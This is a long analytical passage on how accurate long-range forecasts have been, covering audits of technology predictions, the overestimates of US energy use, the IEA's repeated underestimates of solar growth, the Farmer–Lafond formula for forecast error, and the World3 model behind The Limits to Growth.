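*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti report that, by this rule, about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were successful, but only 14% of longer ones.

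A follow-up study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), did not find this drop. It applied the same rule to forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 documents, mostly government and international reports. The forecasts covered population, the economy and energy as well as technology. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts and could establish the outcome of 435, of which 152 (35%) were right. The hit rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that.

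In Mullins's study, 37% of the technology forecasts were right, so its wider range of subjects doesn't explain the disagreement with Fye and colleagues. The choice of documents may explain some of it, since the charitable funder that commissioned the study selected them partly for their analytical rigour.

The flat hit rate is also less impressive because the rule becomes easier to satisfy as lead time grows. The window is six years for a ten-year forecast and 18 years for a thirty-year one. Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, assuming that events could fall anywhere in a 59-year period. On the same assumption, a guess would succeed about 10% of the time at ten years and about 31% at thirty. A hit rate of about 35% is therefore well above chance at ten years but only slightly above it at thirty. These figures are rough, since nobody guesses this way, but they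 suggest that skill fell with lead time in her sample too.

Mullins's statistical test checked only whether each forecasting method was clearly worse than guessing, so it can't support her conclusion that every method did better. Expert opinion passed the test with a hit rate of 17%, below the 21% for guessing, because the gap was small enough to be bad luck. Forecasts from numerical trends did best, at 49%. However, nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report by Gordon and Helmer for RAND, so a weak report may account for the experts' low hit rate. For example, it predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had appeared in 1942.

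### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Forecasts | Lead time | Who judged | Rule | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 years | Panel of eight experts | Happened by 2000 | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20–30 years | Ten Army scientists | Available by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology | Up to 10 years | Research team | Happened near the stated year | 38–39% |
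| Fye and colleagues | Technology | 11 years or more | Research team | Happened near the stated year | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 on several subjects | 10 years or more | Research team | Happened near the stated year | 35% |

Suppose someone forecast in 1990 that a technology would appear in 2020. If the technology appeared in 1998, the forecast is correct if the test is whether the technology was available by 2020, but wrong if the test is whether it appeared within nine years of 2020. If the technology appeared in 2025, the forecast fails the first test and passes the second.

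Of the 423 forecast events that Mullins analyzed statistically, 236 (56%) had happened at some point, but only 152 (36%) had happened near the stated date. A laboratory deciding what to research may care mainly about the 56% rate, but an army deciding when to replace its tanks needs the 36% rate.

The near-the-year rule produces strange results for quantities. Suppose a forecaster said in 1980 that computers would reach a certain speed in 2000, and they reached it in 1994. The forecast passes because the six-year error is no more than 30% of the twenty-year forecast period. But if speed doubles every two years, computers in 2000 are eight times as fast as forecast, which is a log error of −2.1. Yet a forecast that a city will reach 100,000 inhabitants fails if the city stops growing at 99,000.

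Vague forecasts leave more to the judges' interpretation. Albright's judges agreed about satellite broadcasts to homes but not about "new techniques for keeping physically fit". But vagueness doesn't always help the forecaster. Gordon and Helmer's report was among those that needed the most interpretation, and only 16% of its forecasts succeeded. Auditors can also hold forecasters to claims they didn't make. Kott and Perconti did this to some forecasters by rewriting statements of the form "this may be possible if research succeeds" as plain assertions that the technology would be available.

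Hit rates also depend on who judges the forecasts. The Army scientists knew the technology well, but they were grading ideas that had shaped their own field. Mullins's team normally looked for two independent sources for each outcome, which takes longer but relies less on opinion.

Finally, some lists of forecasts are easier to get right than others. Kott and Perconti compare their 76% with the hit rate in a study of mental health care forecasts. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine developments would happen by 2011 and that nine others would not. They were right about 13 of the 18, or 72%. Someone tossing a coin for each item would do at least that well about 5% of the time. Coin tossing is not a useful baseline for the military forecasts, because a random idea for a weapon has far less than an even chance of working.

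### Are futurists any good?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) to answer people who dismissed his views on AI because they thought nobody could predict the distant future. He asked Arb Research to score the predictions in the non-fiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the genre's "Big Three" and their fame doesn't rest on accurate predictions.

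Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally filled in the average lead time of the same author's dated ones. These are the results for predictions at least thirty years ahead:

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the last group | Hit rate counting it as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
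| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky reports the higher rates, which leave out predictions judged neither right nor wrong. Leaving out ambiguous predictions makes sense, but near misses should count as misses, and Arb's table puts both in one category. The difference between the rates is largest for the small group of predictions that were difficult, tied to a date and purely about technology. Asimov got five of these right and one wrong, with four in between, so his hit rate is between 50%, if all four count as misses, and 83%, if all four are left out.

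Some hits are hard to dispute, such as Asimov's 1964 prediction that by 2014 people would use a phone's screen to study documents and photographs and to read from books. Other hits depend on a generous reading. Clarke wrote in the same year that satellites would let a person conduct business from Tahiti or Bali "just as well" as from London. Karnofsky lists this as a correct prediction about 2000, taking "business" to mean a business call. A scorer who took "just as well" literally would mark it wrong for 2000, although Clarke also wrote "perhaps only fifty years from now", which would give him until 2014.

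A literal reading can also help the forecaster. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Sputnik flew eight years later, but Arb marked him wrong because the passage is about old people retiring to the Moon and so seems to mean travel for the masses. Heinlein also predicted that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb initially marked this right, apparently because of autopilots. A reader who thought it was a complete miss objected in the comments on Karnofsky's post, and the data collector agreed to change it to ambiguous.

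The inventor Ray Kurzweil's record is similarly open to interpretation. In 1999 he made predictions for 2009 and 2019. Volunteers later rated about as many of the 2009 predictions true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For the 2019 predictions, false or weakly false ratings outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky places this record between "mediocre" and "fine", but "poor" would be a fair description of the 2019 predictions.

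Karnofsky's best argument is that most detailed, unobvious statements about life in fifty years would be false, so getting nearly half right takes some foresight. He thinks Kahn and Wiener were foolish to be so sure, but that their 45% hit rate is still respectable. A sceptic can reply that nobody knows how well a typical educated person would have done on the same statements, and Karnofsky says he has no clear benchmark. Arb did rate each prediction's difficulty. Heinlein got only one of the 17 difficult ones right, leaving out the ambiguous case, while Asimov and Clarke got about half or more of theirs right.

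The sample may also be less neutral than Karnofsky intended. One reader suggested that science-fiction writers whose futures soon looked absurd would not have become classics. Another thought reports by consultancies and think tanks would be a better comparison for modern AI forecasts, and guessed that they would do somewhat worse than the three writers. The reports Mullins scored are roughly of this kind. Their 35% hit rate is a little lower than Asimov's or Clarke's, but their forecasts also had to get the timing right to count as hits.

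The evidence supports a modest version of Karnofsky's view. A hit rate between a third and a half is high enough to make a thoughtful person's prediction worth considering, but too low to justify planning around any single prediction.

### What old lists can and cannot teach

Muehlhauser, who had commissioned Mullins's study, was more pessimistic. He concluded in a later review for Open Philanthropy that it is hard to learn much from old forecasting exercises.

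Vague wording makes some forecasts hard to check. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast is. Even when the wording is clear, the outcome may be hard to find. A 1980 report predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000, and people disagree about where a city ends.

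Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. Someone who got half of their predictions right was well calibrated if they gave each a 50% chance, but very overconfident if they gave each 90%. A forecaster can also get a perfect score by predicting only the obvious, and audits rarely have a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation or a poll from the time, to show how hard the predictions were.

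Muehlhauser adds that forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because few expected anyone to check their forecasts. If one method did better than another, it is usually impossible to say why, since nobody assigned methods to forecasters at random.

Recent audits solve some of these problems. Kott and Perconti chose statements that judges could assess and set a fairly clear standard for success, but their audit lacked probabilities and a baseline. Arb's difficulty ratings partly make up for a missing baseline, though the scorers had to guess decades later what had once seemed obvious. Mullins calculated a rate for random guessing, but Muehlhauser found that rate unconvincing and advised against drawing major conclusions from her study.

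The psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on expert political judgment comes closest to meeting all the objections. He asked experts for probabilities on questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. Random guessing, which would be right a third of the time, provides a baseline. The questions looked up to 25 years ahead, but Tetlock's 2005 book mostly covers forecasts of five years or less. Accuracy fell with lead time, but less than Muehlhauser had expected from the common claim that expert accuracy declines toward chance five years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues published further evidence on the longer forecasts in 2023. These questions are about politics and economics, and experts may be better or worse at forecasting technology.

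Hausfather and colleagues' audit of seventeen climate projections avoids many of these problems because it compared numbers with published records and with a no-change forecast. Comparing numbers also shows how large an error was, which a hit rate cannot do. On Kahn and Wiener's list, an invention that arrived in 2001, a year late, would count as a miss, the same as human hibernation, which has not been achieved.

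## Trends carried too far and trends bent too soon

Most long-range forecasts of quantities start from a past trend, so the forecaster's main decision is how long the trend will last. Energy forecasters have both expected trends to last too long and expected them to end too soon. American forecasters of the early 1970s greatly overestimated energy use because they assumed it would keep growing at its post-war rate. In successive editions of its outlook, the IEA assumed that the growth of solar power was about to level off, and its projections were far too low.

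### American energy use in 2000

In the last official US forecast before the 1973 oil embargo, Dupree and West projected that the country would use 201 exajoules of energy in 2000. Actual use was 103 exajoules. Craig and colleagues report that Dupree and West had assumed growth of 3.6% a year, close to the rate of the two preceding decades.

The log error is ln(201/103), or 0.67. Over about 28 years, that is a growth error of 2.4 percentage points a year. Working back from 201 exajoules at 3.6% a year gives a starting level of about 75, and going from 75 to 103 in 28 years takes growth of only about 1.2% a year. The table shows how the gap widens if both rates stay constant. (Actual growth was less even than this.)

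| Years after the forecast | At 3.6% a year (EJ) | At 1.2% a year (EJ) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89 | 79 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 106 | 84 | 1.27 |
| 20 | 152 | 94 | 1.61 |
| 28 | 201 | 103 | 1.95 |

The forecast is wrong by the same proportion each year, and the error compounds. It is only 13% too high after five years, which its author could plausibly blame on a recession, but almost double the actual figure after 28 years.

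A no-change forecast of 75 exajoules would have had a log error of −0.32, less than half the size of Dupree and West's error. Their skill relative to the no-change forecast is therefore about −1.1, which is poor for a quantity that did grow. Their forecast was close to a trend forecast, so extending the past growth rate would have done about as badly.

In 1975 Dupree lowered the figure to 172 exajoules to allow for higher prices and new government policies, but this was still 67% too high. On a log scale, he had removed only about a quarter of the original error, even though he now knew about the embargo.

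Craig and colleagues say a major weakness of trend projection is that it discourages forecasters from looking for the forces behind a trend. American firms and households had little reason to save energy until the 1973 oil embargo gave them one.

### Electricity's share

The engineer Chauncey Starr extended a different trend, the share of American energy used to generate electricity. That share had been growing by 2.6% a year for decades (a share of 20% would become about 20.5% a year later), so he projected that it would reach 50% in 2000. The actual share was 33%, a log error of 0.42.

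Starr did not consider in his article that a share cannot exceed 100%. A share that reaches 50% in 2000 and keeps growing at 2.6% a year passes that limit in about 2027. The trend therefore had to slow down before then, but this doesn't prove that 50% in 2000 was too high.

Forecasters can keep a projected share below 100% by extrapolating its odds, which are the share divided by one minus the share. Odds can grow forever without the share reaching 100%. Starr's trend implies a share of about 23% in 1970, and extending the odds from there at their 1970 growth rate gives about 45% in 2000. This is closer to the outcome than 50%, but most of the error remains, because growth in electricity's share slowed long before the share neared 100%.

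Errors like these multiply when a planner combines two trends. Someone who multiplied Starr's share by Dupree and West's total would have expected about 100 exajoules to be used for electricity generation in 2000. The actual figure was about 34, so the combined forecast was nearly three times too high, although neither part was off by more than a factor of two.

Such expectations influenced investment. In a 1962 report written to promote nuclear power, the US Atomic Energy Commission used the historical growth of electricity demand to argue that the country would need many nuclear plants. Utilities subsidised the early orders, often with government help. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth in electricity use dropped to a few per cent a year, and the cost of nuclear plants did not fall as the commission had expected. By the 1980s, utilities had stopped ordering new plants.

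### The IEA's record on solar power

Lopez, Pourjamal and Breyer of LUT University in Finland compared the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 with what happened in *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?* (2025). In a pv magazine column written with Dominik Keiner, Lopez and Breyer report that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but that the agency greatly underestimated the growth of renewable electricity, especially solar.

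Pielke (2025) examined the same data in *Hits and Misses* and also found that the baseline scenarios matched total demand well. Total demand was fairly easy to forecast because it rose almost in a straight line, apart from dips during the financial crisis and the pandemic. Its components were harder to forecast. In its editions of 2006 to 2008, the IEA expected a boom in coal to continue and one in solar to stop. It projected a massive increase in electricity from coal, but had cut that projection substantially by 2010.

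The auditors are not neutral. Their group has published a scenario with 63.4 terawatts of solar panels in 2050, about four times the highest figure in any outlook they audited, and Breyer has criticised the IEA for at least a decade. This is little reason to doubt their comparison of published projections with statistics, which Pielke, who has no such scenario to defend, interprets the same way, but it is more reason to doubt their explanation of why the IEA was wrong.

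Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, describes a well-known chart by Auke Hoekstra that plots the IEA's projections of yearly solar installations against the actual figures. Each edition of the projections starts from the latest actual level and stays flat. Installations rise over the following year, so the next edition starts higher, but the agency again assumes no growth.

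The 2015 edition did this for renewables as a whole, with yearly additions leveling off at 144 gigawatts through 2040 in its main scenario, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015). WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026) reports that the IEA expects almost 4,800 gigawatts of additions in 2026–2031, nearly 60% more than in the previous six years. That implies about 3,000 gigawatts in 2020–2025, or 500 a year. Within a decade, yearly additions were about 3.5 times the 2015 projection.

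### How a flat line goes wrong

A hypothetical example shows why errors of this kind are easy to overlook at first. Suppose annual solar installations have long grown by 25% a year and reached 1 unit this year, bringing total capacity to 5 units. A forecaster predicts that installations will stay at 1 unit a year, but they keep growing by 25%.

| Years ahead | Actual yearly additions ÷ forecast | Actual total capacity ÷ forecast |
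|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 3.1 |

After one year, the forecast of total capacity is only 4% too low. If the forecaster publishes a new edition every year and readers compare only the latest one with the latest statistics, they'll always see a small error and miss the large errors in older editions.

The assumption about installations also affects the expected cost. Makers of mass-produced goods usually find cheaper methods as they produce more. Analysts describe this with an experience curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Suppose solar panels become 20% cheaper with each doubling. In the example, flat installations triple cumulative production in ten years, so the cost falls by 30%. With continued growth, cumulative production rises more than ninefold and the cost falls by 51%. A modeller who assumes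 flat installations therefore forecasts a slower fall in cost, which then makes flat installations look reasonable.

There is evidence that energy modellers underestimated how fast solar costs would fall. In 2015 the Energy Watch Group, a German-led campaign group, complained that solar investment costs had already fallen to the level the IEA assumed for 2025 to 2040. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, from the large models that climate researchers use. The average was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but the actual rate was about 15%. Over ten years, the average projection implies a fall of 23%, whereas the cost fell by about 80%, so the projected cost for 2020 was nearly four times the real one.

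Policy assumptions have the same effect, as do the IEA's assumptions of weak grids and scarce finance in its Current Policies Scenario.

### Testing the IEA's defence

The IEA defends its scenarios by saying they aren't forecasts. That could explain why edition after edition was too low on solar, since solar will keep exceeding a baseline that leaves out new government support if governments keep adding it.

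Pielke finds that yearly solar additions have far exceeded even the normative scenarios, in which modellers can assume whatever policies it takes to reach the goal. Actual policies have been weaker than those scenarios require, so policy can't be the whole explanation. The most ambitious scenario in the audit, the net-zero scenario of 2022, has solar additions peak at 657 gigawatts a year in 2040. The world added 593 gigawatts in 2024, according to Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, and 634 in 2025, according to the pseudonymous blogger Cremieux in *Predicting Solar*. The 2025 figure is within 4% of the scenario's peak, fifteen years early.

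An IEA normative scenario describes one route to a goal, not an upper limit for each technology. A world that reaches net zero with more nuclear power, for example, needs less solar. But modellers choose the route partly by what they expect to be cheap and practical, and those expectations can be wrong whatever governments do. According to Pielke, nuclear generation has been below every normative scenario since 2010. Slow policy may explain that shortfall, but not why solar has exceeded the scenarios.

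Lopez and colleagues suggest two technical causes. They think the IEA's model includes only large batteries owned by utilities, leaving out those in homes and electric cars. They also say the 2022 scenario uses too little electricity to produce hydrogen-based fuels. Including the smaller batteries or producing more of these fuels with electricity would make room for more solar power in the model. Both explanations are plausible, but the scenarios by Lopez and colleagues differ from the IEA's on these same points, and comparing old projections with outcomes can't show which features caused the error.

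The IEA also publishes an annual report on renewables that it does call a forecast, so the disclaimer doesn't apply to it. The 2025 edition forecast about 3.6 terawatts of new solar in 2025–2030 (pv magazine, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025), and the IEA has since forecast the same total for 2026–2031 (Touriño Jacobo, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, 2026). Both average about 600 gigawatts a year, slightly less than the world installed in 2025, so here too the IEA expects yearly additions to stop growing.

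The defence therefore excuses only part of the baseline error, which came from the agency's mistaken expectations about the technology as well as its rule about which policies to include.

### The newest outlook

The IEA published its latest outlook in November 2026, after a disruption to shipping through the Strait of Hormuz had cut oil and gas supplies. Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026) reports that solar panels will produce more electricity than coal plants by 2035 if governments carry out the policies they have announced. Révolution Énergétique's *Le monde ne se décarbone pas assez vite* reports that solar generation reaches almost 32,000 terawatt-hours in 2050 in the new net-zero scenario, which describes a path to a target rather than a forecast. That is nearly a fifth more than the roughly 27,000 in the 2022 version.

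The IEA still forecasts flat yearly solar additions. The Current Policies Scenario in its 2025 outlook averages about 540 gigawatts a year to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. By Cremieux's reading, the central scenario in the 2026 edition has about 600 gigawatts a year until 2040. Koomey described this pattern of a higher starting point followed by no growth.

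This time a flat forecast of solar additions may be more accurate than the trend, at least at first. China connected 111 gigawatts of solar in the first nine months of 2026, 54% less than in the same months of 2025, when developers were rushing to finish projects before pricing rules changed. Cremieux estimates from this that the world will add about 515 gigawatts in 2026, which would be the first substantial fall in annual additions since the industry began growing rapidly. A simple trend rule gives 772 gigawatts. If the estimate is right, the log error for 2026 will be 0.40 for the trend rule and 0.15 for a flat forecast of 600 gigawatts.

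One year is weak evidence about 2040, and the rush to install in 2025 explains part of the fall. But critics of the IEA have been extrapolating too. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expect annual installations worldwide to reach one terawatt between 2025 and 2030, and perhaps three terawatts during the 2030s. Starting from 515 gigawatts in 2026, additions would have to grow by about 18% a year to reach one terawatt in 2030. That is possible, but the IEA's past errors don't make it certain.

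### How wide the range should be

A forecaster who extends a trend should also say how far the outcome might be from it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for estimating that distance and tested it on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer.

Let *y*ₜ be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year *t*. They assume that

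*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ.

Here μ is the average yearly change, called the drift, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and *n*ₜ is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation *K*. This process is a random walk with drift, and its shocks are permanent. If a shortage makes solar panels 10% more expensive this year, next year's change starts from the higher price. Someone who instead fits a straight line through the data assumes the price will return to that line, and so underestimates how far from it the price can move.

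The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last *m* yearly changes and extends it for τ years, the lead time. The error has two sources:

- Future shocks add up. Each has variance *K*², so τ independent shocks have variance *K*²τ.
- The estimated drift is slightly wrong. An average of *m* changes has variance *K*²/*m*, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake in each of the τ years. This multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ², which gives *K*²τ²/*m*.

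The shocks in the past data are independent of the future ones, so the variances add:

variance of the log error = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*).

Farmer and Lafond found that *K* is typically about 0.1 for a technology whose cost falls by 10% a year, the average rate for solar panels since 1980. The table uses that value to compare a forecaster with five years of data to one with thirty. "Typical error" is the standard deviation of the log error.

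| Lead time | τ + τ²/*m*, *m* = 5 | Typical error, *m* = 5 | τ + τ²/*m*, *m* = 30 | Typical error, *m* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 0.11 | 1.03 | 0.10 |
| 5 years | 10 | 0.32 | 5.8 | 0.24 |
| 10 years | 30 | 0.55 | 13.3 | 0.37 |
| 20 years | 100 | 1.00 | 33.3 | 0.58 |

Using thirty years of data instead of five hardly improves a forecast of next year's cost, but it reduces the typical error in a forecast twenty years ahead from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 1.8.

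Uncertainty about the true trend and future shocks contribute equally to the error when a forecast looks as many years ahead as there are years of data. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the trend contributes more. A forecaster who has seven years of data on some measure of AI and looks ten years ahead is past that point.

The forecaster must also estimate *K* from the same data, which multiplies the expected squared error, measured against the estimated *K*, by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). This increases the squared error by only 7% with thirty years of data but doubles it with five, which raises the typical ten-year error from 0.55 to 0.77.

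Farmer and Lafond tested the method with hindcasts. From each possible past year, they used only the previous five yearly changes in cost to forecast every later year in their data, up to twenty years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with lead time much as a random walk predicts, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for shocks that persist. A year in which the cost falls unusually fast, for example, tends to be followed by another. Such persistence makes long-range errors larger. With moderate persistence (0.5 in their notation), thirty years of data and a lead time of ten years, I calculate from their formula that the typical error is about 30% larger than in the table.

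The choice of technologies makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power and crude oil. They judged this from the complete records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The test therefore excludes cases like a 1960s forecast that nuclear power would get cheaper.

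A forecast with a wide range can still be informative. Using data to 2013, Farmer and Lafond put the chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at roughly 5%. They could be fairly sure of the direction because the expected fall over 17 years was large compared with the likely error. Technologies that improve faster tend to be less predictable. If a technology's cost falls at a logarithmic rate of 0.5 a year, about as fast as computer hardware's, their fitted line gives a *K* of about 0.4. With five years of data, the typical ten-year error is then a factor of nine.

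The formula can also help identify misses too large to be ordinary bad luck. Dupree and West had about twenty years of steady growth to use in forecasting 28 years ahead, so τ + τ²/*m* is about 67. If growth in energy use normally varied by 3 percentage points from year to year, the typical log error would be 0.25. Theirs was 0.67, or 2.7 times as large, which should happen in only about one in a hundred such forecasts. More likely, the drift itself changed in the 1970s, which a random walk with constant drift does not allow for.

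The IEA's solar errors also look systematic. If a forecaster's estimate of the growth rate is unbiased, outcomes should fall on both sides of the forecasts over time. Successive editions forecast overlapping periods, so thirty years of outlooks amount to far fewer than thirty independent tests, but repeated errors in the same direction still suggest that the assumed growth rate was wrong.

### Trends, experience curves and experts

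Unlike a trend in time, an experience curve includes a possible reason for falling costs, cumulative production, but the two methods give similar forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares them on past data and finds that their errors usually have the same sign and a similar size, with experience curves only slightly more accurate.

This is to be expected when production grows steadily. If cost is proportional to *x*⁻ᵇ, where *x* is cumulative production, and *x* grows at a constant rate *g*, then cost falls at the constant rate *bg*, so the experience curve is also a trend in time. The two forecasts differ only if *g* changes, and then the user of an experience curve has to forecast production as well. An experience curve combined with the IEA's projection of flat installations would still have overestimated costs.

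Experts can take account of things that a trend leaves out, such as a promising laboratory result or a planned subsidy. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this helps by comparing experts' earlier estimates of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with forecasts from two kinds of model, one that extends the cost trend over time and one that uses an experience curve. The models' ranges contained the actual costs much more often than the experts' ranges, and the models' middle estimates were closer.

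Both the experts and the models underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because policies, markets and social pressure changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six results are not independent, because one change affected several technologies at once. All the costs also come from a single year. The study is good evidence that the experts were overconfident, but weaker evidence that trend models will usually be too pessimistic.

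Experts have erred the other way on nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond cite a finding that for several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three. The cost had generally been rising, but forecasters expected it to start falling. The cost of solar power was already falling, and modellers doubted that this would continue. In both cases, following the past trend would have produced better forecasts.

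### When to trust a trend

Extending a trend is most justified when a single mass-produced technology has a long cost record and the forecast looks no further ahead than the record goes back. Solar panels had such a record by 2013. Their price per watt had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 since 1956, through recessions, oil shocks and several changes of government policy. The record has to be for the technology being forecast, because price trends differ greatly between energy technologies. The price of coal has shown no overall trend in 150 years, and nuclear power became more expensive over the decades when solar became cheaper.

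Trends in how much people use or build deserve less confidence than trends in cost. They depend on prices, rules and habits, so they can change within a few years, as American energy use did after 1973 and Chinese solar installations did in 2026. Growth in yearly installations also has to slow eventually, because the world's need for electricity is limited. But as Starr's case shows, knowing about a distant limit does little to help predict when growth will slow.

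A forecaster who expects a trend to bend should name a cause and say roughly when it will act. China's change in pricing rules was such a cause, since developers knew the date and hurried to beat it. Saying that growth can't continue like this is not enough, because the IEA's modellers could have said the same in every year that growth continued.

For lead times of a year or two, a forecaster may be able to count planned projects instead of extending a curve. Cremieux tried thirteen rules for forecasting the construction of American solar, wind, battery and gas plants from the register of planned projects. All of them missed, but projecting from the previous year's construction missed by much more. The method depends on good records. Britain's planning database implied 17 gigawatts of new solar in 2025, but it lists permissions, which don't commit anyone to build, and developers built less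 than one gigawatt.

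## Causes left out of the model

A trend forecast contains no causes. Governments and research institutes usually prefer models that include causes such as income, prices and population, because they hope to foresee when a trend will change. These models can still be badly wrong if the modellers left out or held fixed a cause that later changes. Better figures for income or prices won't correct this error.

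### How an omission stays hidden

In an invented example, the growth rate of a country's energy use equals the growth rate of its income minus the rate at which its machines and buildings become more efficient. For decades income grows by 4% a year and efficiency by 1%, so energy use grows by 3%. A modeller with data on income but not on efficiency finds that energy use grows three quarters as fast as income, and her model fits the past perfectly.

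Then income growth slows to 3% a year and efficiency starts to improve by 2.5%, so energy use grows by only 0.5%.

| What the modeller assumes | Forecast growth of energy use | Growth error (points a year) | Forecast ÷ outcome after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income keeps growing by 4% | 3% | 2.5 | 1.65 |
| Income grows by 3%, which is correct | 2.25% | 1.75 | 1.42 |

Knowing future income exactly would have removed only 30% of the forecaster's error. The other 70% is response error, in the terms of conditional scoring. More data from the same decades would not have helped the forecaster, because efficiency and income always moved together during that period.

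### Technology that responded to prices

Hudson and Jorgenson's 1979 forecast of American energy use in 2000 came from a model that left out relevant causes. The forecast was more than 60% too high because it overestimated growth by 2.3 percentage points a year, although the energy prices they assumed for 2000 were about right.

Their method was econometric, which means estimating from past data how strongly energy use responds to prices and income, and then assuming that these responses stay the same. Craig and colleagues point out that this treats the economy as rigid, although some of the method's advocates liked to stress how dynamic markets are.

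A rough calculation shows how much a fixed response matters. If a 1% rise in price always cuts energy use by 0.3% in such a model, the modeller would have to multiply the price by about five, or (168/103)^(1/0.3), to bring the forecast down from 168 exajoules to the actual 103. This fits the later finding that models of this type gave the right total for 2000 only with prices several times higher than the real ones.

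The American economy used much less energy in 2000 than forecast, even without high energy prices that year, because it had been through the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979. According to Craig and colleagues, the shift towards efficiency that followed the shocks was still in place about two decades later. A firm that bought efficient motors when oil was expensive did not go back to wasteful ones when oil became cheap. Energy use in 2000 therefore depended on past prices, and the technology and laws those prices had led to, as well as on current prices.

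This cause was already known in 1979. Earlier in the decade, physicists meeting at Princeton had compared American energy use with the minimum thermodynamics allows and found great potential for improvement. Almost all the later engineering studies, which added up energy use appliance by appliance, concluded that the country was far less efficient than made economic sense. Nearly all the forecasts of the period were too high, so many of them probably left this cause out.

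An engineer who builds a model up from appliances can easily add a new standard for refrigerators, but may be too optimistic about inventions that fail in the market, or overlook how people respond to prices and income. Utilities have increasingly combined the two approaches. Jorgenson himself later became a leading advocate of representing technological change better in economic models.

### How World3 works

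*The Limits to Growth* (1972) set off the best-known dispute about omitted causes. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, a private group concerned with global problems. They used a computer model called World3 to simulate the world from 1900 to 2100.

World3 has five linked sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. The modellers represent each sector with stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, and flows, which change those quantities. Births, for example, add to the stock of people and deaths subtract from it. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) describes two feedback loops that produce exponential growth. More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later, and more industrial capital allows more investment, which adds to capital.

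Depletion works against growth. As the best deposits run out, industry has to devote a larger share of its capital to extraction, which leaves less for everything else. In simplified form, the growth rate of industrial capital is

*s*(1 − *f*)/*c* − 1/*L*,

where *f* is the share of capital used to obtain resources, *c* is the capital needed for one unit of yearly output, *s* is the share of output that industry reinvests, and *L* is how many years capital lasts. Take *s* = 0.3, *c* = 3 and *L* = 14. When extraction uses 5% of capital, the stock grows by 2.4% a year. At about 29% it stops growing, and at 50% it shrinks by 2.1% a year. In the full model, food production and services compete for the same output, so they decline too, and population follows.

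The modellers ran twelve scenarios. Most of the later debate concerns four of them, which Herrington, in *Update to limits to growth*, summarises roughly as follows:

| Scenario | Assumptions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Resource depletion causes collapse |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Pollution causes collapse |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally rapid technical progress | The rising cost of technology causes declines but no collapse |
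| Stabilised world | The same technology, plus smaller families and a deliberate limit on industrial output | Population and welfare level off |

Herrington also points out that the turning points in all of the book's scenario graphs come after 2000, although critics have often claimed that the book predicted resources would run out by 1990.

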